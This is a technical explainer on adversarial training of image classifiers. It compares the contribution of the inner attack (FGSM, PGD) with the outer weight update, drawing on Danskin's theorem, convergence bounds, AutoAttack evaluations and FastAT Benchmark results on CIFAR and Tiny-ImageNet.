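# Inner maximisation or outer minimisation: which matters more in adversarial training of neural networks

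## What are the two halves of adversarial training, and how could one matter more?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An image classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are copies whose pixels have been changed so slightly that a person notices no difference. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training and fits the network to them under their correct labels. It alternates between an attack, which searches for alterations that worsen the network's predictions, and an update, which changes the network's weights to reduce the effect of those alterations. Researchers have worked on both and disagree about which one limits the robustness of the finished network.

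In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced an early version of adversarial training that took little enough computation for routine use. They altered each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, and GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, assigned the photograph a different class. They also trained a network for handwritten digits on a mix of clean and altered images, using much larger alterations, and its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

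### The min-max objective

Adversarial training requires a definition of "slightly". The usual one fixes a number $\epsilon$ and allows any alteration $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The perturbation set is then $S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$, which forms a box around the image. Other norms give other shapes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. An adversarial example for a correctly classified image $x$ is any valid image $x + \delta$, with $\delta$ in $S$, that the network misclassifies.

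The standard statement of the training problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Averaged over a training set of $n$ images, it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the network puts little probability on the correct class. The inner maximisation takes the weights as given and looks for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation looks for weights that keep even that worst loss low. The order matters: the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the weights.

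If the value of this objective is close to zero, no allowed alteration of a training image can fool the network, because the loss is small at every point of the box. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, because an attack that stops short of it underestimates the objective.

### One training iteration

In practice both halves run on small batches, and one iteration goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images, often 128, and give each one a random starting alteration $\delta^{(0)}$ inside $S$.
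2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and push any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. Repeat this $K$ times.
3. Hold the resulting alterations constant and compute how the loss on the altered images changes with each weight.
4. Change the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then draw the next batch.

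The second step is projected gradient descent with $K$ steps, or PGD-K (it climbs rather than descends, but the name has stuck):

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\Pi_S$ is the projection back into the perturbation set, which for a box just means clipping each coordinate. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues makes the whole move at once:

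$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 8 brightness levels and seven attack steps of 2 levels each. Seven steps can move a pixel 14 levels, nearly the box's full width of 16. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so PGD-7 needs about eight such pairs of passes per weight update, compared with one for ordinary training. The inner half therefore uses most of the compute, which is one reason people care whether it is worth it.

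The third step holds the alteration constant, even though the best alteration changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this under smoothness conditions if the attack has found a true maximum.

### The linear case, where one step is enough

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. The classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ and predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. If $y$ is the true class, the margin $y(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. Take $w = (1, -2)$, $x = (0.5, -0.2)$, $y = +1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The margin is $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$.

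The margin falls the most when each coordinate moves 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so $\delta = (-0.1, +0.1)$. The altered input is $(0.4, -0.1)$ and its margin is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. The other three corners of the box give 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and no interior point gives a margin below 0.6. FGSM finds this same $\delta$ because the gradient of a linear model's logistic loss points along $-yw$ whatever the input, so more steps could not lower the margin further.

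The margin fell by 0.3, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times (1 + 2)$. This holds in general, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, so the maximisation drops out of the objective and leaves an ordinary training loss:

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x)\right)\right)$$

The same formula explains why small alterations to images do so much harm. With two inputs and an average absolute weight of 1.5, the drop is 0.3. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so with the same average the drop would be about 461.

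For linear models, FGSM already solves the inner half, so any remaining difference between two training runs must come from the outer half.

Deep networks lose this guarantee because the gradient changes as the input moves. For example, suppose the input has a single coordinate, and moving it by $\delta$, anywhere between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, changes the loss by $\delta - 200\delta^3$. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to $+0.1$, where the loss is 0.1 *lower* than at the start. PGD with small steps from zero stops at about $+0.04$, where the loss is 0.027 higher. The true maximum is a gain of 0.1 at the opposite edge, $-0.1$. PGD reaches it only if it starts below about $-0.04$, which happens roughly three times in ten with a uniform random start. Inputs to real networks have thousands of coordinates, and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial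 Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) notes that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. Every training attack for a deep network is therefore an approximation, and nobody knows exactly how far it falls short of the maximum.

### Measuring robustness with a separate attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because the result depends on it. With the same weights, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. A better attack might succeed where these failed, so each figure is an upper bound on the true robustness, and the lowest is the most informative.

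The gap can be far larger than ten points when a network exhibits gradient masking, meaning that its gradients mislead attacks that follow them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks bypassed six of those completely and the seventh partially. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on it. The paper also lists symptoms of gradient masking: one-step attacks work better than multi-step ones, alterations computed on another network work better than those computed on the network itself, and random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.

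AutoAttack, now the usual test, was designed to address the same problem. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss that stays the same when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest alteration that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models with deterministic defences. All but one scored lower than in the original paper, 13 by more than 10 percentage points.

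In one of those models, masking arose simply from the size of the raw outputs. The model kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under the full ensemble. Its outputs were so large that the computed probability of the correct class rounded to one and the gradient rounded to zero, so the attack had no gradient to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, made ordinary PGD work again.

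Adversarial training especially needs a test attack that differs from the training attack, because training on a one-step attack can reach a low loss in two very different ways (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, 2017). The network may be robust, so that no allowed alteration raises the loss much. Or the loss surface may bend sharply close to each image, so that the one-step attack misses the damaging alterations that remain all around. A score from the training attack cannot distinguish the two. The researchers found the second kind of solution in an Inception v3 network trained with one-step attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. One-step alterations computed on the network itself produced 26.6% errors, while those computed on a different, undefended network produced 36.3%, which is one of the symptoms above.

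This also changes how to read the drop to 17.9% in 2014, because Goodfellow and colleagues tested with the same FGSM attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM training at large $\epsilon$ gave no robustness against PGD.

### What "matters more" can mean

Both halves are necessary in an obvious sense. Without an attack there are no altered images to learn from, and without an update nothing gets learned. A useful comparison has to be about variation. Hold one half fixed, vary the other over choices that a competent practitioner might really make, and record how far robust accuracy moves under a strong test attack. Then swap the roles. If $R(a, u)$ is the robust accuracy that training attack $a$ and outer procedure $u$ produce together, the two quantities to compare are

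$$\max_a R(a, u_0) - \min_a R(a, u_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_u R(a_0, u) - \min_u R(a_0, u)$$

with $u_0$ and $a_0$ as the fixed choices.

Which half matters more depends a good deal on which training choices count as realistic. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods using the same network, data and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training reached 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while multi-step PGD training with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final model, reached 50.49%. The spread from the attack is therefore about 13 points. It shrinks to under 3 points if the weakest attack anyone would seriously use is N-FGSM, a one-step attack that starts from wider random noise and reached 47.77%. On the outer side, PGD training without weight averaging reached 44.33%, about 6 points less than with it.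 The attack therefore matters about twice as much as averaging if plain FGSM counts as a realistic choice, but only about half as much if N-FGSM is the weakest attack considered.

A second complication is that the halves interact. The outer half produces the weights, which determine the loss surface that the next attack has to climb. This is how the false solution described by Tramèr and colleagues arises. An effect measured by changing one half while the other stays fixed may not carry over when the other half is different.

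Several recent papers use one side of this design. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) keeps a ten-step attack fixed while comparing classic adversarial training with TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into new weights, and repeats its tests with AutoAttack and 100-step attacks to rule out a weak test as the explanation for its results. Fewer studies test changes to both sides. *MMARD* (2025) does so for robust distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger robust one. Replacing the function that the attack maximises lowered robustness significantly, while replacing part of the training loss lowered it slightly. This result favours the inner half, but it covers only one alternative on each side, and the inner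 change was to the function being maximised rather than to how well the attack maximises it.

"Inner" and "outer" are in fact too coarse for sorting experiments. Five kinds of choice come up again and again:

| Choice | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality | How close the training attack gets to its maximum | Number of steps, step size, random starts |
| Attack objective | Which function the training attack climbs | Cross-entropy, the gap between class scores |
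| Perturbation set | Which alterations the attack may use | The norm, the size of $\epsilon$ |
| Training loss | Which function the weight update lowers | Cross-entropy on altered images, TRADES |
| Update rule | How gradients become final weights | Optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay, weight averaging |

Search quality and the attack objective belong to the inner half, and the training loss and update rule belong to the outer half. The perturbation set doesn't fit in either, because enlarging it gives the attack more room and also makes the update's task harder. Gowal and colleagues changed the problem without improving the search when they raised the training $\epsilon$ from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%.

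Other cases also involve both halves. TRADES includes its own maximisation, so adopting it changes both the attack objective and the training loss unless the experimenter deliberately separates them. GradAlign, one of the methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark, adds a penalty to the training loss when gradients at neighbouring inputs point in different directions. This is formally an outer change, but it improves the inner search by keeping a one-step attack accurate. Smooth activation functions, which are part of the network's architecture, may help both halves. Gowal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that they let weak attacks find harder examples and also give better weight gradients. There is no neutral way to classify such cases, so it is better to say which mechanism produces the effect, where anyone has checked.

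### Two opposing expectations

One might expect a defence to be only as good as the attack it trained on, because if the search misses the damaging alterations, the network isn't trained to resist them. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* says the quality of the whole procedure is "tied directly to how well we are able to perform the maximization". *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that when the attack's solutions fall well short of the maximum, they can give a misleading direction for the weight update, and adds that practitioners usually stop the search early anyway. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) calls the quality and efficiency of the inner maximisation "crucial". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists attack strength first among the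 things on which adversarial training depends, ahead of restarts, the shape of the perturbation set and the capacity of the network.

The opposite view is that most reasonable attacks supply adequate examples and that learning from them is the hard part. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) complained that research had concentrated on the attack and "critically overlooked" the outer half. Using PGD-10 as the training attack, they found that weight gradients were larger and more variable than in ordinary training. The gradients grew further after the learning rate was cut, whereas in ordinary training they shrink. Standard optimisers converge more slowly on gradients like these. *Amata* (2020) adjusts the number of attack steps during training, based on the related idea that good solutions to the inner problem may be unnecessary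 early on. Pan and Yao's results also support this view, since some well-designed one-step methods matched or beat standard PGD training with much less computation.

Mądry and colleagues provided evidence for both sides. They advised training a network of sufficiently high capacity against "the strongest possible adversary". Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, gave every image the same class because they could not fit such strong examples.

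If the attack limits robustness, robust accuracy should keep rising as the training attack gets stronger, and changing the loss or optimiser should have little effect if the attack stays the same. If learning limits it, the gains from a stronger attack should level off early, and runs that use the same attack but different losses or optimisers should differ widely in robust accuracy. Both could also be true at different attack strengths, with the attack limiting robustness while it is weak and learning limiting it once the attack is strong enough.

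## Does the theory require the training attack to find the worst case?

Danskin's theorem justifies computing the weight update with the worst alteration held fixed, but only if the attack has found the true maximum. PGD is not guaranteed to find that maximum on a deep network.

### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, write the worst-case loss as $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, the theorem needs a compact perturbation set (closed and bounded, as the box is) and a loss that is differentiable in the weights for every allowed alteration. The weight gradient must also vary continuously with the weights and the alteration. Then $\phi$ has a slope in every direction $h$:

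$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all alterations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable and

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

with $\delta^*$ held fixed on the right-hand side. This is the gradient that adversarial training computes.

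A one-weight example shows why the gradient can ignore how the worst alteration shifts with the weight. Let the loss be $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. For $\theta$ in the same range, the worst alteration is $\delta^* = \theta$ and the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$, which has slope $\theta$. Differentiating the original loss with $\delta$ held fixed gives $\delta$, which also equals $\theta$ at the maximum. The chain rule adds a term, the slope of the loss in $\delta$ times the rate at which $\delta^*$ changes with the weight. At a maximum inside the allowed range, this term is zero because the slope in $\delta$ is zero. At an edge, it is normally zero because a slight change in the weight doesn't move the maximiser.

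Suppose the attack stops halfway, at $\delta = \theta/2$. The update then uses a slope of $\theta/2$, half the correct value. The sign is still right, so with one weight this only slows training, but with millions of weights a similar error can also change the direction of the step.

Real networks break the theorem's conditions in two ways. First, many use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that these kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. Second, PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem requires the global maximum. They therefore applied the theorem to a smaller region of the perturbation set, where the local maximum is the highest point. The update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, but the argument does not cover the rest of the set.

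*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attack is inexact, and relies on the observation that training works anyway. Mądry and colleagues also pointed to a steadily falling training loss, but they measured that loss on the examples PGD found, so it would have fallen in the same way even if PGD had been missing much worse alterations.

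### Do random restarts find the global maximum?

More direct evidence comes from running PGD repeatedly on the same image. Mądry and colleagues started it from 20 random points in the box and found that the loss rose consistently and levelled off at similar values after a few steps. They then ran 100,000 starts on each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

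The runs found different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does.

This is good evidence that PGD's result depends little on where it starts. It is much weaker evidence that PGD finds the global maximum, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Random starts are a poor way to look for them in a space this large. Suppose PGD reaches a higher maximum only if 17 particular pixel values, out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, start in the correct half of their range. Only one random start in 131,072 would meet that condition, so 100,000 starts would all miss the maximum nearly half the time. Runs can also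 agree because they are all stuck. In the masked model described earlier, whose gradients rounded to zero, restarts would probably have agreed very closely.

Small differences in loss can also matter for accuracy. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was 93.2% accurate under 40-step PGD with one start and 90.4% accurate with 20 starts, so the extra starts caused it to misclassify another 2.8% of the images.

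### Measuring how far the attack has converged

Nobody can compute the distance to an unknown global maximum, but it is possible to check whether an attack has any obvious way left to improve. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure they called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ be the input gradient at the attack's current alteration $\delta$. Then

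$$c(\delta) = \max_{\delta' \in S} \; (\delta' - \delta) \cdot g$$

If the loss were linear from the current point, $c$ would be the most the attack could still increase it by moving elsewhere in the box. A smaller $c$ is better, and when $c$ is zero, the attack cannot improve further by following the gradient.

For the infinity norm the maximum has a closed form. The term $\delta \cdot g$ doesn't depend on $\delta'$, so it comes out of the maximisation. What remains is the largest value of $\delta' \cdot g$ over the box, and since the box limits each coordinate separately, the best choice is $\delta'_j = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_j)$. That contributes $\epsilon |g_j|$ per coordinate, and therefore

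$$c(\delta) = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g = \sum_j \left(\epsilon |g_j| - \delta_j g_j\right)$$

No term in the sum can be negative. A term is zero when the gradient for that pixel is zero or when the pixel is already at the edge the gradient points to. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = (0.1, 0.05)$ and $g = (2, -1)$, the formula gives $0.3 - 0.15 = 0.15$. All of this comes from the second pixel, which should be at $-0.1$.

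The measure takes almost no extra computation, because PGD computes $g$ anyway, but it is local. In the earlier one-coordinate example, where an alteration $\delta$ changed the loss by $\delta - 200\delta^3$, PGD could stop at about $+0.04$. The gradient there is zero, so $c$ is zero, although the opposite edge of the box raises the loss nearly four times as much. The measure is also zero at about $-0.04$, a local *minimum* of the loss.

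### The convergence bound

Wang and colleagues used the measure to bound the effect of an imperfect attack on training. Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss averaged over the training images, and suppose the attack always reaches $c \le \tau$. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The gradients are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a limited rate. The weight gradient changes by at most $\ell_{\theta\theta}$ per unit of change in the weights and $\ell_{\theta x}$ per unit of change in the input, and the input gradient by at most $\ell_{x\theta}$ per unit of change in the weights.
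- Within each image's box, the loss is $\mu$-strongly concave in the input. It curves downward everywhere, at a rate of at least $\mu$.
- The noise from computing gradients on small batches has variance of at most $\sigma^2$.

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the initial value of $\rho$ and its minimum, and let $M = \ell_{\theta\theta} + \ell_{\theta x}\ell_{x\theta}/\mu$. With a learning rate of $\sqrt{\Delta/(TM\sigma^2)}$ and at least $M\Delta/\sigma^2$ updates, $T$ updates give

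$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \rho(\theta_t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2\,\ell_{\theta x}^2\,\tau}{\mu}$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the true objective, which should approach zero as training settles. The first term on the right halves when the number of updates $T$ quadruples. The second term doesn't depend on $T$, so removing it takes a more precise attack rather than more training.

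The second term comes from error in the weight gradient. Under strong concavity, an alteration with $c \le \tau$ lies within $\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$ of the true maximum, so the weight gradient is off by at most $\ell_{\theta x}\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$. The one-weight example above meets the assumption, with $\mu$ and $\ell_{\theta x}$ both equal to 1. At $\theta = 0.5$, the attack that stops halfway returns 0.25 and has $c = 0.1875$. The bound on the weight gradient's error is then about 0.43, and the actual error is 0.25.

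Strong concavity is the doubtful assumption, because it permits only one maximum in each box. Mądry and colleagues found many, with lower loss between them. Wang and colleagues defended the assumption by citing a link to distributionally robust optimisation, a related theory in which an adversary shifts the whole data distribution. They also noted that the inner problem gets closer to concave as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Even so, the bound probably doesn't cover ordinary training at 8/255. It doesn't cover the linear classifier either, because logistic loss is convex in the input. FGSM still solves that case exactly, so the assumption, though sufficient for the bound, isn't necessary for training to work.

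### Precise attacks help late and can hurt early

Wang and colleagues' experiments did not fully match the bound, which suggests that more precision is always at least as good. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded $c$ along the way. PGD-10 converged best at epoch 10 and less well at epochs 60 and 100. When they replaced PGD with plain FGSM for only the first 20 epochs, the final network was *more* robust. The later PGD attacks also converged better, with $c$ below 0.1 for over 35% of their examples, up from under 30%.

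They turned this into a training schedule in which PGD stops perturbing an image as soon as $c$ falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and declines linearly to zero by epoch 100. They compared this schedule with standard PGD-10 training and with an older schedule that adds attack steps as training goes on. The C&W attack in the results below, named after Carlini and Wagner, targets the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy.

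| Training schedule | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD-10 | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Gradually more steps | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Declining FOSC threshold | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

Accuracy rises most on unaltered images, by about six points, compared with 2.4 under PGD-20 and 0.9 under C&W. On a much wider network, training with the declining threshold reached 48.70% under PGD-20 and 47.27% under C&W, against 45.8% and 46.8% for standard adversarial training. Those baseline figures match the ones Mądry and colleagues had published, so some of the difference may come from the training code. All of these tests predate AutoAttack.

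To explain why a precise attack hurts at the start of training, Wang and colleagues conjectured that very hard examples interfere with learning useful features. This interference would be a problem for the outer minimisation, and the bound has no term for it.

The theory partly explains why crude attacks are tolerable early in training. A step against an inexact gradient still goes downhill on the true objective if the error is smaller than the true gradient. The true gradient is large far from a solution but shrinks close to one, where the same error can send the step uphill. This fits the pattern only loosely, since Dabouei and colleagues measured weight gradients that grew late in training. Convergence quality is also not the same as the number of attack steps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, going from 10 to 40 steps barely changed final robustness.

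### When several alterations tie for worst

Even an attack that finds the maximum loss can lead to an update in the wrong direction if other alterations produce the same loss.

Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary from Danskin's theorem that doesn't always hold. It says that if $\bar\delta$ is any maximiser and the weight gradient $h$ there isn't zero, a small step along $-h$ lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof computed the slope along $+h$, which is at least $\|h\|^2$ because the maximum in Danskin's formula includes $\bar\delta$. Since the loss rises along $+h$, they inferred that it falls along $-h$. That would be correct for a smooth function, but a maximum over many alterations can have kinks, where the loss can rise in both directions.

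Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues refuted the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) with a counterexample in which the step raises the robust loss at any learning rate. Cevher, one of the paper's authors, gives a very short version in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). Let the loss be $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the update moves $\theta$ below zero and the worst-case loss rises.

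In the example above, $\theta = 0$ was already the best possible weight, so no step could have helped. With a second weight, a step can help. Let the loss be $\theta_1 + 2\delta\theta_2$, which makes the worst-case loss $\theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$, and start from $(0, 0)$. Every $\delta$ again gives the same loss there, and for $\delta = 1$ the weight gradient is $(1, 2)$. A step of size $t$ against this gradient leads to $(-t, -2t)$, where the worst-case loss is $-t + 4t = 3t$, so it rises for every $t > 0$. A step of size $t$ against $(1, 0)$ would have lowered it by $t$.

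Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause much the same trouble. Starting from $(0, 0.01)$, the worst alteration is unique and the gradient $(1, 2)$ is correct, yet any step larger than about 0.013 still raises the worst-case loss. Near-ties also seem to be common in practice. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* shows that attacks from different starting points end at clearly separate alterations with nearly equal losses, as did the restart experiments of Mądry and colleagues. The similar losses make PGD look reliable as a search method, but because they belong to separate alterations, they are also a reason to doubt the gradient it supplies.

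Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several adversarial examples per image. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets it out, the method makes $m$ altered versions of the batch, computes the weight gradient $g_i$ for each, and finds the weighted average with the smallest norm:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i g_i \Big\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

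The update then steps against that average. If the average isn't zero, a small enough step lowers the loss on all $m$ versions. In the two-weight example, $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ give the gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, and their smallest average is $(1, 0)$, the direction that worked. Each update requires $m$ attacks and $m$ weight gradients.

The measured benefit is narrow. On CIFAR-10, with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales signals using batch statistics), Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training and was more stable than with PGD. On networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which are much more common, PGD training did better, and they wrote that current theory could not explain this. Cevher says in his lectures that, in practice, "the lack of descent does not seem to matter".

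One possible explanation is that PGD starts from a new random point each time it attacks an image. Successive updates may then use different near-tied alterations, and steps against $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ add up to progress along $(1, 0)$. Ordinary training would then get some of the effect of DDi without the extra computation, but this explanation is still a guess.

### What follows for the two halves

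Even a perfect attack doesn't guarantee that training converges. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a linear classifier in which attacker and learner take turns, each giving its best response to the other's last move. They proved that this process may never converge, even though a robust equilibrium exists. The same can happen with the loss $\theta\delta$ if $\theta$ is also limited to the range from $-1$ to $1$. The attacker picks the $\delta$ with the same sign as $\theta$, the learner jumps to the opposite extreme, and both keep switching sign forever. The worst-case loss stays at 1, while $\theta = 0$ would bring it to 0. Smaller weight steps, which are a change to the outer minimisation, would help here.

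The theory therefore requires a unique global maximum for the gradient to be exact, but not for training to make progress. An error in the attack limits how far the weight update can be trusted, but the theory doesn't establish how much that error lowers robust accuracy. The constants $\mu$ and $\ell_{\theta x}$ are unknown for real networks, and no positive $\mu$ exists where a box holds several maxima. The bound concerns the gradient of the training objective and doesn't involve test images. That gradient can be small while the loss is high, as when Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks converged to giving every image the same class. The bound also assumes that the attack and update share one loss, which Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) dispute in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Estimating how much a weaker attack lowers robust accuracy requires experiments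 that vary the attack and test the finished networks.

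## How much does a stronger training attack improve robustness?

In Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, replacing a good one-step attack with multi-step PGD, while keeping the network, data and training schedule fixed, raises accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly one to three percentage points and makes training take about three and a half times as long. Replacing a crude one-step attack with a good one raises accuracy considerably more and takes no extra time.

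### The FastAT Benchmark

The benchmark covers fast adversarial training, which is meant to match PGD training with attacks that need less computation, usually of a single step. Published results for these methods were hard to compare because public leaderboards rank networks that differ in design and training schedule, some of them trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Pan and Yao therefore rewrote every method in one codebase and banned extra data.

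Pan and Yao used every method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they used a close variant, PreActResNet-18. Training lasted 100 epochs in batches of 128, with the same optimiser, weight decay, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation throughout. They set aside 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on them. They reported the mean over three random seeds.

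Comparing methods that use the same outer procedure but different training attacks shows how much the attack affects robustness. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM-RS, random start inside the box | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 s |
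| N-FGSM, wider random start | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s |
| PGD-AT | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 s |
| PGD-AT-WA | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |

The first three methods all take one gradient step, and their training times are nearly the same. They differ mainly in the random noise they add before the step, and on CIFAR-10 this alone changes robust accuracy by more than ten points. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how good a training attack is. Some of the low averages also include failed runs. FGSM-RS has a standard deviation of 5.33 points across its CIFAR-10 seeds, which Pan and Yao link to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness that can occur in one-step training.

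Three differences from the table bear on the question directly:

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM to N-FGSM | +10.49 | +8.24 | +3.92 |
| N-FGSM to PGD-AT-WA | +2.72 | +2.04 | +0.98 |
| PGD-AT to PGD-AT-WA | +6.16 | +5.46 | +2.73 |

The gain from N-FGSM to PGD-AT-WA is the best available estimate of how much multi-step search adds. The gain is small but probably real, since the standard deviations across seeds for both methods are all below half a point. In percentage points, it is smaller on the harder datasets mostly because all accuracies there are lower. Relative to N-FGSM's accuracy, it is 6%, 8% and 5% on the three datasets.

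Even this estimate reflects more than search quality, because N-FGSM's wider starting noise lets it train on alterations outside the box, while PGD stays inside. Some of N-FGSM's strength may come from those larger alterations rather than from finding bad points within the box. If so, a one-step attack confined to the box would trail PGD by more than 2.72 points.

The size of the gain also depends on the test attack. Under PGD with 50 steps, PGD-AT-WA beats N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 by only 1.10 points, and some other one-step methods beat PGD-AT-WA. FGSM-UAP, described below, scores 55.77% against 54.17% for PGD-AT-WA. Under AutoAttack, FGSM-UAP instead trails by about a point, so testing these networks with PGD alone could have wrongly suggested that multi-step training reduces robustness.

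### What separates the two PGD rows

The second-largest difference in the CIFAR-10 column is between two versions of PGD training, PGD-AT and PGD-AT-WA. Pan and Yao list them as separate methods, apparently distinguished by weight averaging ("WA"), but also state that every method in the benchmark used weight averaging. If it did, the two methods would be the same, and their results would differ only by chance.

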